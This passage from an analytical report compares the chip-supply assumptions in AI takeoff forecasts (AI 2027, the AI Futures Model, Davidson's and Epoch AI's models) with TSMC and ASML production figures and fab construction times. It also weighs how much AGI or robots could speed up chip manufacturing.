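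| New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Computing power per unit of area improves about 1.35-fold a year, continuing a trend that Epoch AI measured. The area grows about 1.65-fold a year, which Dean estimates by asking which part of the supply chain would run short first.

Dean didn't expect wafer supply to limit AI chip production. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the output of TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer lines, which sometimes ran at only 70 per cent of capacity. He calculated that AI chips would need no more than about 40 per cent of those lines by 2027, even if their production doubled every year.

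The tighter limits were packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024 but expected growth of about 1.6-fold a year afterwards. Dean thought suppliers would beat those plans and double their output each year. He divided that growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gives roughly 1.65-fold a year.

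Dean expects wafer supply to limit chip production after 2027, and growth in production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. The lower figure is equivalent to an instantaneous rate of 22 per cent a year, the same as in Davidson's takeoff model. Dean estimates that TSMC's lines expand by about 15 per cent a year, so his 1.25-fold figure still allows for AI companies taking wafers from other customers.

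This slowdown would take time to affect the stock of chips. If chips keep improving 1.35-fold a year and none wear out, total compute still doubles in 2028, to about 200 million H100-equivalents, compared with 234 million without the wafer limit. By the end of 2030, the total is 660 million with the limit and almost 1.2 billion without it. A forecast that ends in 2027, or even 2028, therefore depends very little on how fast the world can build new fabs.

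AI has only a small effect on these numbers. Dean expects AI companies to automate some chip design in 2027, mostly for specialised chips that run AI systems. He expects this to raise computing power per unit of area to 2.4 times that of the H100, instead of 2.2 times on the ordinary trend, and to add about 5 million H100-equivalents to the 100 million. He keeps the effect small because further improvements are getting harder and because he expects most automated research to go into software.

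In AI 2027, OpenBrain's compute grows faster than the world total because the company takes a larger share of the world's chips. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, with the world total growing tenfold and the company's share growing fourfold. Davidson's takeoff model relies on the same kind of shift.

Dean thought a wafer shortage before 2028 was very unlikely, but wafers have already run short. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, AI will take about 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027, and TSMC won't be able to build enough capacity for at least two more years. Dean's 40 per cent also covered the 5-nanometer lines, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's report draws on SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which describes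 a sudden surge in demand as several companies moved their AI chips to the 3-nanometer process at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, well above his 2.25, so his forecast of total compute was not necessarily too high. AI companies may have reached the wafer limit sooner because they were buying chips faster than he assumed.

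### Robot factories after superintelligence

Chips have little influence on the timing of AI 2027 because the scenario relies on software progress. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics expect. A shortage of compute could keep AI from improving quickly, and factory construction times and regulation could keep it from changing the economy quickly. With both, takeoff might last decades, since AI would have to automate some chip factories before becoming much more intelligent. AI 2027 rejects the first bottleneck on the grounds that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips.

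The second bottleneck remains when superintelligence arrives. According to Knowt's study notes on the scenario, *AI 2027*, factories produce a million robots a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment. The robot economy then doubles in about a year, and faster after that. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) reports that the historical comparison for this build-up is bomber production in the Second World War.

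The one-year doubling is close to the estimates by Forethought and Binder. A million robots a month by mid-2028 is much harder to defend. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after a surge in demand, whereas AI 2027 reaches 12 million robots a year about six months after superintelligence. Chinese builders take at least six months to finish an ordinary robot factory. AI 2027 counts more than just humanoids, and superintelligent managers might convert car plants faster than people can, but the mid-2028 date still leaves almost no time to build new factories.

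Bomber production is a reasonable comparison for robot production, because car plants can switch to making robots, but for chips it has the same weakness as Davidson's munitions figures. The robots might not need many new fabs at first. On Binder's figures, running an extra 12 million robots takes about 3 million AI chips. Even if each of those chips counts as several H100s, that is a small part of the 60 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects in 2027. But that supply also has to run the superintelligent AI systems and their research, and Dean's estimates stop before the robot boom begins.

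### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the forecasting models behind AI 2027. It forecasts when AI will reach milestones ranging from an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. The model starts from the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, then adjusts it for changes in compute, human labour and the help AI gives researchers.

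In the AI Futures Model, AI speeds up only software research. The developers say they don't model the automation of hardware research, chip production or the wider economy. The model is simpler in this respect than GATE and Davidson's takeoff model, two older models that let AI do hardware research.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, uses his own judgement to correct for the omission. The model gives a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder within three years, and he raises this to 60 per cent. One of his two main reasons is that AI might automate hardware and the economy, where he thinks "a year might be enough" to make a substantial difference. A year could be enough to design new chips and make them in existing fabs, but it is far too short to build new fabs at anything like present construction times. His smaller adjustment to the chance of a takeoff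 within one year, from 26 to 30 per cent, is consistent with this.

The omission matters most when software progress slows. The group considers a case where AI improves only in research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research then takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get faster in only 38 per cent of simulations. In some of the others, progress slows and AI reaches superintelligence only after compute has grown further. AI that could build fabs might shorten that wait considerably, but the model adds compute at a rate its creators set in advance.

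The group expects growth in compute to slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe that draws on the AI Futures Project's newer work, projects that annual growth in global compute will fall from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected 435 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030. An earlier draft of the *Compute Forecast* puts the project's newer estimate at 300 gigawatts.

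These figures imply that the slowdown starts almost immediately. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026. If capacity grows 2.2-fold in 2026, it reaches 66 gigawatts, and then needs to grow only about 1.5-fold a year on average to reach 300 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Computing power would grow somewhat faster than capacity in gigawatts, since newer chips do more computation per watt. These figures also cover the whole world, whereas the AI Futures Model follows a leading developer, which can increase its share.

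Europe 2031 checks its forecast of about 370 gigawatts by 2031 against the supply of lithography machines. It assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by then, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 if half their capacity went to AI. Reaching the forecast would take about 340 gigawatts of new chips, roughly 40 per cent of the machines' total capacity, before replacing any that wear out. This is demanding but possible if the expected number of machines is built. If AI helped ASML build more machines, the limit would rise, but neither forecast includes this.

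### What slower compute does to the dates

The AI Futures Project gives a rough measure of how much its forecast dates depend on compute. The simpler of AI 2027's two timelines models, with median settings, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The newer AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. Slower growth in compute and human labour accounts for about one of those five years, and including the compute that researchers need for experiments accounts for about another. Most of the rest comes from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

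The takeoff model behind AI 2027 held compute fixed, so AI either improved itself very quickly or took a very long time to reach superintelligence. In the AI Futures Model, the chip supply keeps growing, which the group says makes the slowest takeoffs less likely.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a larger effect with a separate model. It uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which grow more slowly than past spending. In this scenario, which the paper calls illustrative, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for harder tasks or higher reliability. The four-year delay suggests that the AI Futures Model's one-year estimate for the effect of slower inputs could be too low, although the two models forecast different milestones and slow compute growth by different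 amounts.

The forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) combines three methods, based respectively on METR's measurements, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. If developers go as fast as is technically feasible, the authors' median dates for an Automated Coder are January 2030 (Lifland), November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2029 (Halstead). C.C. Wei estimates that a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so one started in August 2026, when the update was published, would probably not reach it by any of these dates.

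### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

The slowdown in the AI Futures Project's newer forecast comes from the supply of machines. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay for its newsletter Gradient Updates, expects a slowdown mainly because of how investors behave. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how much a much larger AI system would earn, so investors don't want to pay for a 1,000-fold increase in compute at once.
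2. They pay for a smaller increase, wait for the developer to release a product, and look at the returns before investing more.
3. Each increase is harder to deliver than the last, because a developer that once rented chips now needs new data centres, then power plants, and eventually new fabs.
4. Investors therefore wait longer for each result, and compute grows more slowly.

Epoch AI estimates how long each kind of project takes:

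| Main task | One developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

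Upgrading a fab involves a wait of 12 to 18 months for new equipment, most of it from ASML, followed by installation and ramp-up. For a new fab, Epoch AI starts with the roughly three years it took to build TSMC's first Arizona plant and adds time for permits and other preparation. The total is at the upper end of Wei's range. Epoch AI concludes from the whole table that the lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute.

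The effect builds up over time. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment moves that date to about 2035. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose each round of investment raises compute 2.2-fold and the first round takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each round takes about four months longer than the one before. The fifth takes 2.4 years, and compute reaches $1 trillion after a little over nine years.

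The date is sensitive to the assumption about lead times. If they lengthen by only four months for each tenfold increase, which Epoch AI thinks is possible, the same calculation reaches $1 trillion in about 2032. Epoch AI also expects that developers can keep increasing their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their compute for training.

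The second step is the weakest. A longer lead time delays compute, but it slows compute growth only if investors wait for one project's results before paying for the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks might let investors judge a system's value sooner, and that companies can start the permit process before they have the money. It also points to xAI's Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build instead of the typical one to two years.

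Investors have not waited so far. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expects its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth has slowed a little, as Epoch AI predicted, but the calculation above implies that it should fall to about 1.8-fold a year by the second round.

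The rest of the industry is also spending before it sees results. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies will rise about 75 per cent in 2026, from $400 billion in 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

The lead times have proved more accurate than the claim about investors. TSMC's shortage of 3-nanometer capacity is expected to last at least two more years, about as long as Epoch AI assumes it takes to upgrade a fab. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC had underestimated demand for years. TSMC was the cautious investor here, as it has to commit money years before its customers do and can be left with empty fabs if they change their minds. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* likewise finds that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely despite booming investment.

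Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that growth in compute and investment will probably continue to 2030. This conflicts with Epoch's lead-time essay, which predicts that investors will become more cautious as projects get larger and slower. The conflict is limited because *AI 2030* argues mainly that continued growth is feasible, and it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might stop. OpenAI's spending plans favour *AI 2030* for now, but OpenAI made them while revenue was rising quickly and investors had less reason to hesitate.

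### How long an outside forecast stays useful

A model can reasonably treat chip supply as an external input for two or three years, because nearly all the wafers will come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. TSMC, for example, expects capacity for its 2-nanometer process and the next one, A16, to grow by 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce. Better AI could still improve chip designs, raise yields or speed up tool installation in that time, but it could not add many leading-edge fabs.

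The forecasts become much less reliable once AI has had time to build fabs. Suppose an outside forecast has fab capacity growing 1.25-fold a year, but AI and robots start building fabs today. The first ones open in three years, and capacity then doubles every year. The forecast is right for the first three years, but actual capacity is 2.6 times the forecast after five years and 27 times after ten. If robots could open the first fabs after one year, actual capacity would be 2.6 times the forecast after three years.

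A model can take chip supply from an outside forecast until AI starts to speed up fab construction, which could be some years after AI can write all of a company's code. Such a forecast is good enough for Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, November 2027, and probably for Lifland's, January 2030. But Lifland also leaves a 10 per cent chance that an Automated Coder arrives after October 2070. The number of lithography machines that ASML can make by 2031 is almost no help in predicting how much compute developers will have over four decades.

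## The assumptions against the chip industry's record since 2022

The years since 2022 are a rough test of the growth rates in these models, because AI companies have often wanted more chips than the industry could supply. Packaging capacity and demand for AI wafers have been doubling roughly every 14 months. Chip production as a whole has grown much more slowly, at rates within the 10 to 40 per cent a year that Davidson considers plausible after wake-up. No broad measure of production comes close to the one-year doubling that Forethought and Binder expect from an automated economy.

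### Growth rates from company figures

TSMC's revenue rose by 36 per cent in 2025, to $122 billion, and the company expects it to rise another 44 per cent in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its capital spending, which pays for buildings and tools, was $40.9 billion in 2025, according to AllMind's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. TSMC has budgeted $60 to $64 billion for 2026.

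Capacity has grown much faster at some steps of production than at others. The Tribune (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 3-nanometer capacity to grow by about 25 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, and its capacity for CoWoS, its main method of packaging AI chips with their memory, to grow by more than 80 per cent a year. TSMC projects that demand for AI accelerator wafers will be 11 times as high in 2026 as in 2022, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

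ASML sold 44 EUV lithography machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. All but a few were "low-NA" machines, the standard type. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity for low-NA machines at about 65.

The next table converts these figures into growth rates and doubling times. It also includes TSMC's wafer shipments and plans for 2-nanometer capacity, Dean's figure for high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI's independent estimate of the world's AI computing capacity.

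| Measure | Period | Rise per year | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 230% | 119% | 0.6 years |
| High-bandwidth memory capacity | 2024 | 150% | 92% | 0.8 years |
| Demand for AI accelerator wafers at TSMC | 2022–2026 | 82% | 60% | 1.2 years |
| CoWoS packaging capacity | 2022–2027 | 80% | 59% | 1.2 years |
| TSMC 2-nanometer and A16 capacity | 2026–2028 | 70% | 53% | 1.3 years |
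| TSMC capital spending | 2025–2026 | 52% | 42% | 1.7 years |
| TSMC revenue | 2024–2026 | 40% | 34% | 2.1 years |
| TSMC 3-nanometer capacity | 2022–2027 | 25% | 22% | 3.1 years |
| Low-NA EUV machines sold per year | 2024–2026 | 24% | 22% | 3.2 years |
| TSMC wafer shipments, all processes | 2025 | 16% | 15% | 4.7 years |

Some of these figures are company plans rather than results. Davidson's range implies doubling times of 1.7 to 6.9 years. His central estimate of 22 per cent matches the growth of both 3-nanometer capacity and EUV sales. The match is partly luck, because the EUV figure depends heavily on the years chosen, and EUV sales rose by only 9 per cent in 2025.

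Everything in the table that grew faster than 50 per cent a year started small within a much larger industry. Advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's January earnings call. TSMC could expand it quickly with money and engineers from the rest of the business, but the whole industry can't expand that way. The 2-nanometer process started from nothing, so its early growth is also a poor guide to how fast total capacity can grow.

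TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of growth across its advanced processes, which it defines as 7 nanometers and below. The 3-nanometer process brought in about two-fifths of advanced revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the 2-nanometer process brought in about a tenth in the third. If 2-nanometer output doubled over a year, 3-nanometer output grew by 25 per cent and older lines stayed the same, total advanced output would rise by about 20 per cent. The figure could be lower, because TSMC is converting some 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work.

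The 16 per cent rise in TSMC's wafer shipments in 2025 does not show how fast the company could expand, because packaging and memory limited AI chip production more than wafer supply did for much of the boom, and demand for other chips was weak for part of it. According to Statementdog, TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI. Growth in wafer output from 2026 onwards will therefore be a better test of the assumptions about fabs.

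ASML's figures count the machines sold each year, not the machines in use, so chipmakers gain capacity even in a year when sales are flat. They also get more wafers from the machines they already own. In a July interview with its two top executives, ASML (2026) describes strong demand for upgrades that raise the output of installed machines, many of them software changes that take little machine time.

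Fabs that make AI processors won't get all of the extra machines either. ASML expects its 2026 revenue from memory makers to rise by 75 per cent and its revenue from advanced logic, which includes AI processors, by about 25 per cent. AI will still benefit from the new memory capacity, because some of it will be used to make high-bandwidth memory.

### Where the growth in AI compute came from

AI compute has grown several times faster than wafer production because other things improved too. The amount of new AI compute made in a year has three factors:

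new AI compute = wafers made × share of wafers used for AI chips × compute per wafer

Only the first factor tests an assumption about fabs. Higher prices raise chipmakers' revenue but don't add any compute.

TSMC's figures show that its wafer shipments grew 1.16-fold in 2025. An 11-fold rise in demand for AI accelerator wafers over four years averages 1.82-fold a year. If AI wafers grew at that rate in 2025, their share of all wafers rose roughly 1.57-fold (1.82 / 1.16). Dean's trend for computing power per unit of chip area adds another factor of 1.35.

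| Source of growth in 2025 | Growth factor | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More wafers | 1.16 | About a sixth |
| Larger share of wafers used for AI | 1.57 | About half |
| Better chips | 1.35 | About a third |
| All three | 2.5 | |

*Parts measured on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply*

The resulting 2.5-fold growth is close to Dean's own forecast for 2025, in which AI compute production rose from 5 to 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure is much higher, at 3.3-fold, and faster improvement in chips could explain the difference. In that case, extra wafers would account for only about an eighth of the growth.

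Extra wafers might also account for more than a sixth of the growth in compute. TSMC's total includes wafers from old lines that can't make AI chips, so the 25 per cent growth of 3-nanometer capacity may be a better measure, and it would raise the share to about a quarter. The 11-fold figure is also uncertain. It describes demand, which TSMC may not have fully met, and TVBS News (2026) gives it for AI and high-performance chips from 2022 to 2027, which is a year longer. With that end date, AI wafers grow 1.6-fold a year and extra wafers account for about a fifth of the growth.

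TSMC's smartphone revenue rose by about 13 per cent in dollars in 2025, so a larger share for AI doesn't mean that phone makers got fewer wafers. Smartphones fell from 35 to 29 per cent of TSMC's revenue that year, while high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other processors, rose from 51 to 58 per cent, according to Manufacturing Dive. High-performance computing accounted for more than three-quarters of the added revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 its share had reached 68 per cent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

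This source of growth will run out fairly soon. If AI accelerators brought in 18 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and their share kept rising 1.57-fold a year, it would pass 100 per cent in 2029. If the share stopped rising, production of AI compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. To keep growth at 2.5-fold, chipmakers would have to increase total wafer output by about 82 per cent a year, more than three times as fast as TSMC has been expanding its 3-nanometer capacity.

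### What revenue leaves out

Davidson used TSMC's revenue as evidence of how fast chip production can grow. But revenue per wafer rose by about 17 per cent in 2025, partly because TSMC sold more advanced wafers. Davidson's model accounts for better chips separately, so using revenue growth to estimate production growth counts part of the improvement twice.

Revenue may be a better guide in 2026, because analysts surveyed by S&P Global (2026) expected TSMC's growth to come mainly from more wafers and fuller use of its fabs, not from higher prices. In July, C.C. Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much but that his customers couldn't survive it, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). But growth from fuller use of existing fabs gives little information about how fast anyone can build new ones.

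The whole chip industry's revenue is now a much worse guide than TSMC's to how fast the industry can expand. A commentator on SemiWiki expects industry revenue to grow by about 45 per cent in 2026, mostly because chips cost more, although wafer prices are stable. With that figure, Davidson's calculation would imply that the industry could expand far faster than it has.

### Why chipmakers held back

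These growth rates come from an industry where people build and equip the fabs, so they can't show how fast robots would do it. The rates probably also understate what people could do, because chipmakers limited their spending for fear of building fabs nobody would need.

TSMC was still cautious three years into the AI boom. In October 2025 it promised to plan prudently for 2026 and kept its 2025 capital spending to no more than $42 billion, according to RTÉ's *TSMC expects AI megatrend to strengthen, as profit blows past forecasts* (2025). ASML reports that some of its other customers were nervous about investing in large factories in 2025 because tariffs might make the equipment much more expensive.

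Wei told analysts in July that each customer honestly reports the demand it expects, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Davidson's estimate for the period after wake-up assumes that the world has largely overcome this caution.

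There is plenty of evidence that TSMC became less cautious in 2026:

- TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July, and LSEG records its finance chief expecting much higher spending over the next three years than over the past three.
- It said in April that it was doubling the pace at which it adds advanced capacity, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026).
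- It is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

The rise in the number of projects matters most for the models because fast growth in the delay equation depends on having many fabs under construction at the same time. TSMC could not have started four times as many fabs if builders, engineers and suppliers had already been working at their limit, but it hasn't yet shown that it can finish them all on schedule.

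TSMC still isn't spending everything it can. The midpoint of its 2026 budget range is about 35 per cent of expected revenue, up from 33 per cent in 2025. Most of the increase in spending therefore comes from higher revenue rather than a greater willingness to take risks. TSMC may also struggle to use the whole budget. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, so it would have to spend at least 40 per cent more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach $60 billion.

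Wei estimates that a fab started in 2026 will reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Wafer production up to 2026 mostly reflects decisions chipmakers made before the latest surge in demand, so it probably understates what a determined industry could do.

The supply of lithography machines is a more direct test of how fast people can expand production. ASML plans to add 30 per cent to its low-NA EUV capacity in 2027 and is looking into adding another 30 per cent in 2028. That would take it from about 65 machines a year to 85 and then 110, a continuous growth rate of 26 per cent a year and a doubling time of 2.6 years. Demand will still exceed ASML's capacity in both years, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

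ASML's plan is good evidence for the middle of Davidson's band. It suggests that doubling leading-edge fabs in one year is well beyond the present supply chain, although the plan is not a physical maximum, since ASML also has to avoid overexpanding. TSMC says it foresees no bottlenecks to its own plans because it arranges tools with suppliers well in advance. A competitor that starts later may have to wait longer for tools.

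### Terafab

Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, could add capacity without TSMC taking all the financial risk. Musk needs chips for his own companies, so he has a reason to build even if established chipmakers think demand might fall.

By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. Wei said that several arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the fab, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese press report. TSMC had also sent a team to Texas to assess sites, and Wei said he didn't want to leave business for others. Competition from new projects may therefore be making TSMC expand faster.

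A deal would make Terafab less useful as a test of Wei's three to five years. If Musk builds and runs the fab himself, its schedule will show whether a well-funded newcomer can move faster than the industry expects. If TSMC runs it, the project will be more like TSMC's Arizona fabs, where an experienced company is expanding in an unfamiliar place. Either way, Terafab will need EUV machines from ASML, and unless ASML makes more of them, some of Terafab's output will replace output from other fabs.

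### Would AGI add much to chip production?

An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab has argued online that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would add little to chip production in its first years. The engineer defines AGI as AI that does all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, and expects it to raise the growth rate of chip production by 20 to 30 per cent over two to three years. Output of all chips would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year instead of 7, and output of advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent instead of 14.

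The 20 to 30 per cent increase applies to the growth rate of output, so after three years the world would be making only 8 to 11 per cent more advanced chips than it would without AGI.

The engineer's main reason is that many steps can't go faster however quickly AI thinks. AI could analyse defects almost instantly, but testing a change would still require running real wafers through thousands of steps, which can take months. New equipment needs weeks or months of test runs. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in a fab. The engineer doesn't expect humanoid robots to help much either, since leading-edge fabs already automate nearly everything except repairs and maintenance.

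The argument gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is right. ASML sold 48 in all of 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports 17 for the third quarter of 2026. Correcting the error makes the argument slightly stronger, because the machines are four times as scarce as the quarterly figure implies.

The starting growth rate of 14 per cent for advanced chips looks too low, however. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity has been growing by about 25 per cent a year, and the rough estimate for all its advanced processes is 20 per cent. Strong demand can also change growth rates by much more than the engineer expects from AGI. ASML's sales of low-NA machines rose by 5 per cent in 2025 and, under its plans, should rise by almost 50 per cent in 2026. AGI that earned a lot of money could therefore speed up chip production by paying for more capacity,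 but the engineer's estimate covers only the work that AI would do.

Software upgrades are another reason to expect somewhat more. If a software change can raise a lithography machine's output almost immediately, AI that writes and tests software quickly might find more such changes. Nobody has estimated how much output this could add, and the gain from any one machine must have a limit. The engineer calls the 20 to 30 per cent figure a guess.

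The engineer would change their mind if AGI helped ASML increase its output from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans, which don't assume AGI, would achieve about a third of that increase by 2028. The test is useful because it measures a bottleneck directly and would give a result well before new fabs reached full output.

A small effect over two to three years is plausible and compatible with much faster growth later. Forethought and Binder describe an economy in which robots build factories, mines and power stations as well as working inside fabs. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots are very unlikely within ten years unless AGI speeds up their development, and this disagreement is much larger than the one about fabs. Even if the robots arrived alongside AGI, at today's construction speeds any new fabs would produce most of their wafers after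 the period the engineer's estimate covers.
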